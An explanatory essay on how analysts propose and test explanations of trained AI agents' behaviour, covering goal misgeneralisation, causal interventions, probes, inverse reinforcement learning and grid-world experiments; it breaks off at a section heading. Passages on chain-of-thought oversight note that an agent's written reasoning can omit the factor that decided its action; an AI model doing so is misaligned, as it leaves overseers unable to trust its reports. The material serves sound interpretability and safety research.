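# How people propose and test explanations of what trained AI agents do

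## What counts as an explanation of an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a trained system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a language model that edits files and runs commands for a user. An agent's policy is the rule, learned in training, that turns what it has observed into its next action. A transcript records the observations, the actions, and any reasoning the agent wrote during one run.

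A behavioural explanation is a claim about what causes an agent's actions, in terms that a person can use to predict what it will do. An example is "It follows the colour of the floor, not the reward." The people who propose and test these claims (analysts, from here on) have to find evidence for them, because training produces a policy without an explanation of why it acts as it does.

### How an agent comes by its behaviour

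Trained agents learn their policies, many of them through reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes as a loop. At each step the agent receives some information about its situation, picks an action, arrives in a new situation and collects a reward, a number computed by the designers' reward function. Training adjusts the agent's neural network to increase the total reward, and the final network is the policy.

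The designers can therefore know every line of the code and every item of the training data and still not know what the agent has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) write in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* that architecture, algorithm and data generally interact in ways too complex for anyone to predict the behaviour from them.

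Part of the reason is that the reward depends only on behaviour in situations that came up in training. Two policies that act alike in all of those situations earn the same reward, even if they would act quite differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how common this is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models for image recognition, medical prediction and language tasks several times, keeping the data and specification fixed and varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the chance events in training. The models scored equally well on new data similar to the training data, but their results differed on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

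Those models only made predictions, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a similar ambiguity in agents, which they describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which the only reward was a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, getting past the obstacles as competently as before. The reward function had been correct throughout. When they placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often, so a small detail of the training data had decided which of the two goals the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, a term they adopted from other researchers. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it more broadly, for any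 kind of machine learning, and adds the condition that the system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise it might fail through incompetence.

### A robot that stops at red doors

Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Its makers trained it in the same building, rewarding quick deliveries and penalising collisions. The doors open automatically. Staff notice that the robot always stops for a few seconds at red doors and never at grey ones, and they want to know why.

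Colour is not the only difference between the doors. The architects picked out the doors on the busiest routes, painted them red, and put a warning sign on each. Every red door also has a glass panel, and during the robot's working hours somebody is always moving behind it. So the robot may be stopping for the paint, for the sign, or for the movement behind the glass. All three explanations fit every transcript the hospital has. They come apart only when somebody changes one feature of a door and leaves the others alone:

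| What the robot stops for | Repaint the door grey | Take down the sign | Clear the people from behind the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red paint | drives on | stops | stops |
| The warning sign | stops | drives on | stops |
| Movement behind the glass | stops | stops | drives on |

### Levels of explanation

Each of these explanations names a cue in the surroundings that sets off the action. A person could accept one of them and still ask why, which calls for another kind of explanation. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) retells an example from the vision scientist David Marr, in which aerodynamics and lift explain why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. The biologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a similar set of four questions about animal behaviour in 1963, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024)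 adapts it to machines, with questions about development, mechanism and function.

It helps to distinguish the cue a trained agent responds to from the goal it works towards as circumstances change. Suppose a robot stops at a red door. If its goal is to avoid collisions, it should also move away from the door when standing there puts it in somebody's path, which a robot that merely halts at red paint would not do. Saying that the robot has a goal doesn't require assuming that it has human wishes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating worrying actions by language models, defines motivations as simple factors that help explain behaviour across many contexts. How far anyone can infer a goal from behaviour is a theoretical question.

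If an agent stops at red doors, one kind of explanation describes how the computation inside it leads from the camera image to the stop. For example, a group of units in its network might respond to red at door height and suppress the signal to the wheels. Another kind describes how training produced the behaviour. Perhaps most collisions in training happened at red doors, so stopping there increased the agent's reward.

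Explanations on different levels can all be true at once. The robot may stop for red paint, do so to avoid collisions, and have learned this because of where people walked during its training. Paint and sign are rival explanations because they answer the same question. Analysts who mix up the levels can end up arguing over two claims that are both true, or make the wrong repair. New paint would stop the delays in this hospital but would not fix the next robot the makers train. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says that people expect different kinds of explanation at different levels, and recommends that researchers make clear which level they are aiming at.

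A language-model agent can be further divided into the trained network and the instructions, roles and tools that people put around it. In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) propose a rule for telling which of these a behaviour comes from. The behaviour probably comes from the network if it persists when the prompts, roles and objectives change, and from the surrounding set-up otherwise. This is a useful first guess, but a behaviour will also persist if every prompt the analyst tries shares the instruction that causes it.

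### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The hospital's records show an association between red doors and stopping. The robot stops whenever the door is red, so the probability of a stop given a red door, written P(stop | red), is 1. Because the records are only observations, they don't show whether the colour affects the robot. The architects' decision is a confounder, a common cause that makes colour, sign and movement vary together although none of them causes the others.

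An intervention sets one variable by force. If the analyst picks doors regardless of their signs and paints them red, the quantity of interest becomes P(stop | do(red)), where "do" marks the forcing. Déletang and colleagues, who apply this notation to agents in small simulated grid worlds, show how the two quantities differ, and the robot makes the sum easy. Suppose that in truth it responds only to the sign, and that half the doors in the building have one. Then

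P(stop | do(red)) = P(stop | red, sign) × P(sign) + P(stop | red, no sign) × P(no sign) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Painting doors grey also gives 0.5, so the colour has no effect, despite the perfect association in the records. The second term concerns red doors without signs. The hospital has none, so someone has to make one to get that number, because it can't be found by observation alone.

A counterfactual concerns one past event. The robot stopped at the red door of the children's ward on Tuesday morning, and the counterfactual question is whether it would have stopped if that door had been grey. The probability that it would have is written P(stop_grey | red, stop), where "stop_grey" means a stop in the version of events with a grey door, and the terms after the bar record what happened. The answer can differ from the intervention's average result. If a wheel had jammed on Tuesday,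 the robot would have stopped there whatever the door's colour, even if red paint usually makes it stop. An analyst with a good simulator can rewind to the moment before the stop, keep the same random seed, change the door's colour and resume the run. Without one, the analyst has to reason from what similar agents do, and Déletang and colleagues concede that no experiment can verify a counterfactual of that kind.

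### Looking inside, and reading what the agent writes

Everything so far is black-box work, which uses only the agent's inputs and outputs. White-box work also reads or changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the activations. If a probe can tell from the robot's activations whether the door ahead is red, the network carries that information but may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews work that removed a property from a network's activations and found that probes do not always detect what the network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they then have to confirm with interventions.

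Language-model agents often write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is the natural place to look for hypotheses about their behaviour, but a chain of thought can sound plausible and still omit the factor that decided the outcome. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested how much a probe adds to the text alone. They fed a model its own written analyses of computer code and trained probes on its activations to detect whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a security flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only that the model had read the text. An intervention gave better evidence, showing a causal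 effect by a narrow margin. Removing the flaw-identifying direction from the activations changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen directions.

Automated interpretability uses a program, usually a language model, to do some of the analyst's work. In the simplest form, the model gets a fixed set of results and writes a description in one pass. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a system that instead works in rounds. In each round, it reads the previous results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments.

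### The analyst's cycle of work

Human analysts follow much the same cycle. They explore, state rival hypotheses, choose a test for which the hypotheses predict different results, run it, and revise. Déletang and colleagues begin by putting the agent in test environments and interfering with it to learn which questions to ask. They then write down a causal model of the hypotheses and query it. *Model Incrimination*, which deals with worrying actions by language-model agents, also starts by generating hypotheses.

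Most of the skill in testing an explanation lies in choosing a test where rival explanations predict different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so it could have been looking for either the colour or the shape. More mazes with yellow lines could not have shown which, so they offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line stood in the way). In CoinRun, they had two explanations of the agent's goal, "move right" and "move to the wall at the end", and further experiments favoured "move right".

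At the hospital, the analyst covers one red door with grey sheeting and another with red sheeting, in case the robot reacts to the sheeting itself. If the robot stops at both doors 20 times out of 20, it doesn't need to see red paint to stop. With the sign taken down, the robot drives on in 18 of 20 runs, and in the other two somebody is standing right against the glass. The analyst now revises the explanation to say that the robot stops for the sign and also for people very close to the door. This explanation makes new predictions, for instance about a sign on a grey door. If the robot had stopped in all three of the original tests, the analyst would have had to consider that any one of the cues is enough on its own, or that the robot was responding to a fourth cue nobody had listed.

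### What makes an explanation good

Analysts need a way to choose between explanations that all look plausible. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two teams produced apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same task, but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

Faithfulness is the most important criterion for safety. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It also distinguishes faithfulness from usefulness, using a hypothetical system that highlights words to explain a model's answers. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust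 answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides.

Prediction of new cases is easier to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it assigns to data the analyst already had, from its fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data that came later. They also want explanations to be simple and hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would raise the score log(accuracy) − complexity. The explanation "the agent stops at red doors, except the one by the kitchen, and except on Sundays" may fit the records perfectly, but each exception adds complexity, and an analyst could as easily have added others.

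The robot shows that an explanation can meet some of these criteria and fail others. "It stops for red paint" is simple, and a nurse can use it to predict what the robot will do at every door in the building, because every red door there has a sign. But it is unfaithful, and its predictions will fail in the first building with unsigned red doors. A printout of all the numbers in the robot's network is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it is useless to the nurse. Visitors will like "It stops to keep people safe" best. If the robot stops mainly because of the sign, this explanation is also the most dangerous of the three, because it suggests that the robot would stop for a child some way behind an unsigned door.

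Making an explanation readable means losing some faithfulness. Saulières describes an attempt to imitate a Mario-playing agent with a decision tree, a branching set of tests that a person can follow. Deeper trees came closer to the agent's performance but were harder to read. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation, so somebody will always find an input on which it is wrong, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than pass or fail a method. How much faithfulness is enough depends on the use. An explanation of the robot that is right at nineteen doors in twenty is good enough for planning deliveries, but may not be good enough for deciding whether to let the robot onto the children's ward.

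## What theory says can be inferred from behaviour

The hospital would like to know the robot's goal before letting it onto the children's ward, because it could use the goal to predict how the robot would act around doors and people it has not encountered. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring from an agent's actions a reward that the agent acts as if it were maximising. This may not be the reward its designers wrote, as the CoinRun agent showed.

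### Many rewards fit one policy

Take a robot with only two places to be, a corridor and a ward. At each step it can stay or cross over, and it collects a reward R that depends only on where it is. It always goes to the ward and stays there. Later rewards count for less: the robot multiplies a reward one step away by a discount factor γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on. If V stands for the total discounted reward from a place onwards, then

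V(ward) = R(ward) / (1 − γ), and V(corridor) = R(corridor) + γ V(ward).

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In every state, the policy's chosen action must lead on average to at least as high a V as any other action would. Oh derives this condition in a few lines in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For this robot, it means that V(ward) ≥ V(corridor), which simplifies to R(ward) ≥ R(corridor).

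So a reward of 0 in the corridor and 1 in the ward fits the robot's behaviour, and so do rewards of −3 and 100. A reward of 5 in both places also fits, because V is then 50 everywhere and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives −1 for the corridor and 1 for the ward. It excludes the constant reward, but only by convention, since the robot would behave identically if the ward's reward were only 0.1 higher than the corridor's.

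### Goal and competence

The condition above assumes that the robot maximises its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They are concerned with machines that learn what a person wants, but their argument uses only the policy, so it applies to any agent. They split the agent into a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's competence and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) equals the agent's policy. The observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer can't rule out any more pairs.

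Every reward then fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. Three odd pairs fit any agent whatever:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- the second pair with both signs flipped, so that the planner picks the worst action for a reward that penalises following the policy.

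Under Armstrong and Mindermann's assumptions, a preference for simple hypotheses would do little to rule out these pairs, even if they seem contrived. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They assume a programming language in which a few operations are short, such as applying a planner to a reward, flipping signs, or turning a policy into a reward for following it. A short program can then derive the policy from the simplest pair that fits, and another can turn the policy into any of the odd pairs, so the odd pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. To conclude that preferring simplicity misleads the observer, they also need the true pair to be considerably more complex than the odd ones.

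The assumption about the language is mild, although Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in some contrived languages and that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is. The weaker assumption is that the true pair is complex, which they state as a conjecture. They argue that a true account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational. These points make it likely that the true pair is complex, but for the argument to work, it must be more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If that program runs the true planner on the true reward, the odd pairs are longer than the true pair, because each has to contain the program. Nobody has shown whether the shortest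 program works this way for people or for trained networks.

Flipping the signs of both the goal and the planner causes trouble even without the conjecture. Suppose the true account of the hospital's robot is that it tries to avoid collisions and plans well. The flipped account is that it seeks collisions and always picks the action that serves this goal worst. A program that minimises need not be longer than one that maximises, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either account. Both also predict the same action at every door in every building. Their predictions differ only if somebody changes the goal or the planner alone, for example if the makers install a better planner and keep the goal. The ambiguity is therefore a serious problem for an analyst who wants to know what a more capable successor would do, though not for one who only wants to predict a policy that is already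 fully known.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must make "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about each other's motives. Analysts also rely on them when they infer a motive from an agent's transcript.

### What the agent expected to happen

A more modest aim is to find out what outcome an agent expected from an action. Some agents learn an estimate, the Q-value, that looks as if it should help. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

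Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, a].

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that nobody can in general recover the expected outcome from such values after training. In their counterexample, an agent is at a fork and rewards aren't discounted. Going up and going down lead to different places, but the best action in each gives a reward of 2. The value of being at the fork is 2 whichever way the agent goes, so it doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. The proof depends on a tie like this, where several policies are optimal.

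The same problem arises for a single action, not only in examples like this one, where an analyst who saw the agent go up would know the route. Suppose two robots learned in different buildings to press a lift button. One learned that the lift always goes to a ward where a delivery earns a reward of 2. The other learned that it goes half the time to a ward where a delivery earns a reward of 4 and half the time to an empty basement. Both robots have a Q-value of 2 for pressing the button.

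The remedy of Yau and colleagues is to record the expected outcomes while the agent learns. Next to each Q-value they keep a "belief map" H(s, a), which holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every pair of state and action. Whenever training changes a Q-value, the same step changes the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) counts the present visit, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results should give the Q-value. For the two lift robots, the sums are 1 × 2 = 2 and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, so their Q-values are equal even though their maps differ. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and Q-value stay consistent throughout training if both start at zero, the agent stores its values in a table, and each state-action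 pair has a fixed reward. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because they start from random numbers, but the maps still looked informative in tests with small networks.

In blackjack, the map of a badly trained agent showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust. In a game where a taxi fetches a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different, equally good routes, so the tie in the proof occurs in practice.

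The theorem does not rule out every explanation made after training. With a simulator, an analyst can run the agent forward and see where it goes. But this shows what happens now, while the agent's values reflect what happened in training, and the two can differ. When Yau and colleagues tested an agent that balanced a pole on a cart, the simulated run came out the same every time, but the map recorded during training was spread over many futures, probably because the agent saw only coarse readings of the pole's position. The map is therefore useful for finding mistaken expectations. It can't be used for an agent whose makers kept no such record, and its inventors say it suits small problems best.

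### Assuming more about the agent

An analyst can infer more by assuming how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a *behavioural model* as a function from rewards to policies, which is a planner chosen in advance. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected return. The agent makes worse mistakes less often, and a higher β makes mistakes rarer overall.

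How often the two-place robot makes mistakes indicates how much the rewards differ. With β = 1, it heads for the ward 71% of the time if the ward is worth 1 more than the corridor, 99% if it is worth 5 more, and 50% if both are worth the same. But β = −1 with the rewards reversed gives the same percentages, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped pair, so the analyst can infer the reward only by assuming a value for β.

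Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly what behaviour leaves ambiguous about the reward. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and the analyst knows β, γ and how actions lead to new states, the policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. The other, *potential shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Neither changes how the reward ranks policies in that environment. If the agent always acts optimally, the analyst learns which policies are best but, except in very simple cases, not how the others rank.

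These harmless-looking changes can affect behaviour when circumstances change. Let the original reward be 0 for each step in the corridor and 1 for each step in the ward, and let Φ be 0 in the corridor and −10 in the ward. At γ = 0.9, the shaped reward gives −9 for entering the ward, 2 for each step spent there and 11 for leaving. It produces the same behaviour as the original, including the same rate of mistakes. At γ = 0.5, the best policy under the original reward is still to go to the ward and stay, but under this shaped reward it is to leave and never return. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour alone doesn't, in general, guarantee that an inferred reward will transfer if the discount factor changes, or if actions lead to new states with different probabilities, however small the difference. On their distance scale from 0 to 1, two rewards that fit the behaviour equally well can then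 be 1 apart. This is a worst case, so an inferred reward may still transfer well.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. An analyst who knows that the robot's reward depends only on where it is can reject the shaped version, which also depends on where it goes next. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general condition for a noisily rational agent with known discounting and dynamics. The agent's behaviour identifies a reward that depends only on the current state, up to a constant, only if every non-constant Φ adds a shaping term that differs between actions in at least one state.

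### Watching the agent in more environments

Observing the two-place robot at γ = 0.5 as well as at 0.9 would also reveal the shaped reward. Skalse and Abate credit a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues with showing that observing an agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity, if the agent follows a noisy-choice model similar to Boltzmann's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a later proof that if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, the learned reward is certain to transfer, even if the analyst can't determine it completely. These matrices list the probabilities of moving between states, and independence means that no environment's matrix is a weighted sum of the others'.

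*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's fixed policy and whose reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If the responding player has d actions or fewer, one pair of policies isn't enough to determine the weights. The paper therefore aims for a reward that predicts approximately the same responses as the true reward, which may be all an analyst needs.

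These results don't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because each assumes a planner. Observing the agent in more environments reveals more of its policy, but the flipped pair of planner and reward still fits everything observed. Evidence about the planner has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's internals, its training, or a population of agents whose goals are known.

### How far a prediction can go

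Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an analyst can predict about an agent in a new environment without identifying everything about the agent. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, which they call *grounding*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for the idea that agents have such a model. It proves that if an agent can handle a wide range of tasks, its policy encodes one. The proof covers only environments the agent can observe fully, and it doesn't show how the agent uses the model.

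Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, whom the AI can't tell apart, and a blood-pressure variable Z that is 1 for two of the types. The AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1 for everyone. Two world models, A and B, agree on everything in training and disagree about the new patients:

| Patient type | Usual Z | Treatments that work in training | Work with Z set to 1, model A | Work with Z set to 1, model B |
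|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 | 0 |

Under model A, treatment 1 helps 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 helps 20%. Under model B, treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps 80%. An AI with model A would therefore choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0, but no record from training shows which model an AI has.

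The records still limit the answer. Let Δ be how much better the AI expects treatment 1 to do than treatment 0. Its lowest possible value is

P₁(Z = 1, works) + P₀(Z = 1, fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in training under each treatment. The highest is 0.8 by a similar sum. The range includes zero, so the analyst can't rule out either treatment. Its width is 2 − P₁(Z = 1) − P₀(Z = 1), or 1.2 here. If 90% of the training patients had had Z = 1, the width would have been 0.2, and the analyst could probably have predicted the choice. Familiar conditions make an agent more predictable, and the formula shows by how much.

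Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. With no known link between the proxy and the recorded outcome, the range is −1 to 1, which includes every possible value. The theory can therefore still narrow the range for an agent that learned the wrong goal, provided that the analyst knows how closely that goal matched the right one in training.

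Some questions cannot be answered however much behavioural data the analyst has. Bellot and colleagues define an agent as intending to be fair if, according to its own model, a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is compatible with both perfect fairness in this sense and a large bias. The analyst also cannot rule out any decision by an agent that knows part of its environment has changed but not how.

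Bellot and colleagues prove that the range can shrink if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has intervened on some of the variables. The agent must have correct beliefs about those environments, so an experiment that only the analyst knows about doesn't count. More directly, the analyst can put the agent in the changed environment and watch what it does. Giving the medical AI a few simulated patients with Z set to 1 would show which treatment it prefers.

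## Experiments that change the agent's surroundings

Watching an agent in a changed environment supports an explanation only if the analyst changed the right thing and knows what would have happened without the change. In 2021, Déletang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described a procedure for such experiments and illustrated it with six small cases. Each takes place in a grid world, where the agent moves one square at a time, usually to reach a reward.

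### A simulator and a causal model

The analyst needs a simulator that runs the agent and its environment together. At each step t, the state of the world w produces an observation o, the observation updates the agent's memory m, and the memory leads to an action a, which changes the world. Chance can enter at any of these points. Déletang and colleagues move all of it into one random seed, ω, and write the loop as four functions:

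wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω), oₜ = O(wₜ, ω), mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω), aₜ = A(mₜ, ω).

A run with a given seed always comes out the same, so if the analyst rewinds it and changes one thing, that change causes any later difference.

A run contains far more detail than an explanation needs. The analyst therefore picks a few variables, such as where the reward is and which way the agent turned, and writes a *structural causal model* of them. This has one equation for each variable, which computes its value from its causes and some chance. For three variables where X can affect Y, and both can affect Z, the equations are

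X = f(U₁), Y = g(X, U₂), Z = h(X, Y, U₃),

where the U terms stand for chance. The intervention do(Y = y) deletes the equation for Y and puts the constant y in its place. The other two equations stay as they were, so Y still affects Z but X no longer affects Y.

Déletang and colleagues estimate the probabilities in the model by counting outcomes, typically over 1,000 runs. They start from a flat prior, which treats all possible probabilities as equally likely before any data come in. For a variable with two outcomes, this works like adding one imaginary run of each outcome. If the agent succeeds in k of n runs, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so 250 successes in 250 runs give 251/252 = 0.996. That number appears repeatedly in their results, and it may often mean that the agent never failed. Forced changes need separate runs, because an agent left to itself might never get into the situations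 they create.

### The T-maze

In the first case, an agent walks up a T-shaped corridor and turns left or right to reach a pill, which is its reward. The floor is either grass or sand. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only in mazes where one type of floor went with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. They trained agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill position. Their text pairs sand with left, but their table of results has agent A turning left on grass, so one of the two must be wrong. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, so this section calls the floors "left-floor" and "right-floor", after the side where agent A found the pill in training.

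In the mazes that agent A knows, both agents find the pill about 99% of the time, so a person watching them could not tell whether each was following the pill or the floor. Déletang and colleagues therefore picked one of the two familiar mazes at random and randomly chose whether to move the pill to the other side. They also ran the experiment with the floor set at random.

| Probability that the agent | Agent A | Agent B |
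|---|---|---|
| goes left when it finds the pill on the left (ordinary runs) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| goes right when it finds the pill on the right (ordinary runs) | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| goes left when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| goes right when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| goes left when the analyst lays the left-floor | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| goes right when the analyst lays the right-floor | 0.987 | 0.497 |

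Let R be the side the pill is on, F the floor, and T the end of the maze the agent reaches. In ordinary runs,

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F, R = left) × P(F | R = left),

where the sum is over the two floors. To get the effect of placing the pill, Déletang and colleagues use the *adjustment formula*:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F, R = left) × P(F).

The two formulas differ only in how they weight each floor. In ordinary runs, a pill on the left always comes with the left-floor, so that floor gets all the weight. When the analyst places the pill, its position carries no information about the floor, so each floor gets its overall share, about half.

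An agent that follows only the floor must therefore score about one half. By the table, it would turn left with probability 0.996 on the left-floor and 1 − 0.987 = 0.013 on the right-floor, wherever the pill was. In ordinary runs with the pill on the left, the floor is always the left-floor, so the agent turns left with probability 0.996 × 1 + 0.013 × 0 = 0.996. When the pill is placed on the left by force, the agent responds to the floor as before, but the floor matches the pill's side only half the time, so the probability falls to 0.996 × 0.5 + 0.013 × 0.5 = 0.505.

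Agent A's actual scores of 0.536 and 0.473 average 0.50. If the pill had attracted it even a little, the average would have been higher. The most likely reason the two scores differ is that the left-floor came up slightly more often than the right-floor. Agent B, by contrast, always finds the pill. It scores about one half when the analyst sets the floor, because the pill is then equally likely to be on either side.

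The adjustment formula gives the right answer only if there are no confounders besides the floor. Moving the pill at random works even if there are others, because a coin toss is unrelated to anything else in the maze. An analyst could therefore discover that the pill doesn't steer agent A without knowing what does. Déletang and colleagues note that finding the actual cause can be much harder.

The experiment also leaves open whether agent A uses the pill when the floor gives no useful information. It shows only that the agent goes by the floor when the two conflict. A maze with a third type of floor would settle the question.

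### The key and the door

Sometimes an analyst wants to know both whether a cue has an effect and how it produces that effect. In another of the grid worlds, the reward lies behind a door that is open or closed at random, and the agent needs a key to open it when it is closed. Agents A and B in this world are unrelated to those in the T-maze. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. Agent A seems to fetch the key only when the door is closed, while agent B always fetches it. Both get the reward in at least 97% of runs.

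Déletang and colleagues wanted to know whether the door affects the reward through the key. If D is the door, K is whether the agent takes the key, and R is whether it gets the reward, the path is D → K → R, and each link needs a test.

Taking the key helps Agent A get the reward, but observation alone hides this. The agent gets the reward in 98.9% of the runs in which it leaves the key behind, because the door is open in almost all of them. When the analyst forces it to go without the key, its success rate drops to 49.7%, roughly the share of doors that are open. When the analyst forces it to take the key, the rate is 97.9%. The key therefore raises the success rate by 48.2 percentage points.

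To test the link from door to key, the analyst sets the door to open or closed. Agent A takes the key with probability 0.998 if the door is closed and 0.513 if it is open, a difference of 0.485. "Only when the door is closed" is therefore too strong a description of agent A, because it still picks up the key in about half the runs with an open door.

The *path-specific effect* combines the two links. For each state d of the door, let

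f(d) = Σ P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) × P(K = k | do(D = d)),

where the sum is over taking and leaving the key. For agent A,

f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978,

f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744.

The difference is 0.234, which is also the product of the two links, 0.482 × 0.485. For agent B, the product is close to zero because the agent takes the key almost equally often whatever the state of the door, with probability 0.998 or 0.996.

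The door's total effect on agent A's success is still small. The agent gets the reward in 96.0% of runs with a closed door and 99.5% with an open one, and because the door's state is random, this difference of 3.5 percentage points is the whole effect. Closing the door blocks the way but also makes the agent fetch the key that unblocks it, and these two effects nearly cancel out. Similarly, the temperature in a well-heated house hardly varies with the cold outside, because the boiler responds to it. An analyst who looked only at success rates would conclude that the door makes no difference to agent A, although the agent's behaviour depends on it.

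The figure of 0.234 is good evidence that the path exists, but it doesn't measure how much the key matters in any one run. The value f(open) = 0.744 is lower than agent A's actual success rate with an open door, which is 99.5%, because the formula uses the key's average effect over both kinds of door and the key only matters when the door is closed. If a closed door is impassable without the key, the path effect is about 0.49 with the door closed and zero with it open, and 0.234 is roughly the average.

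### Memory, new places, a single transcript and a hidden leader

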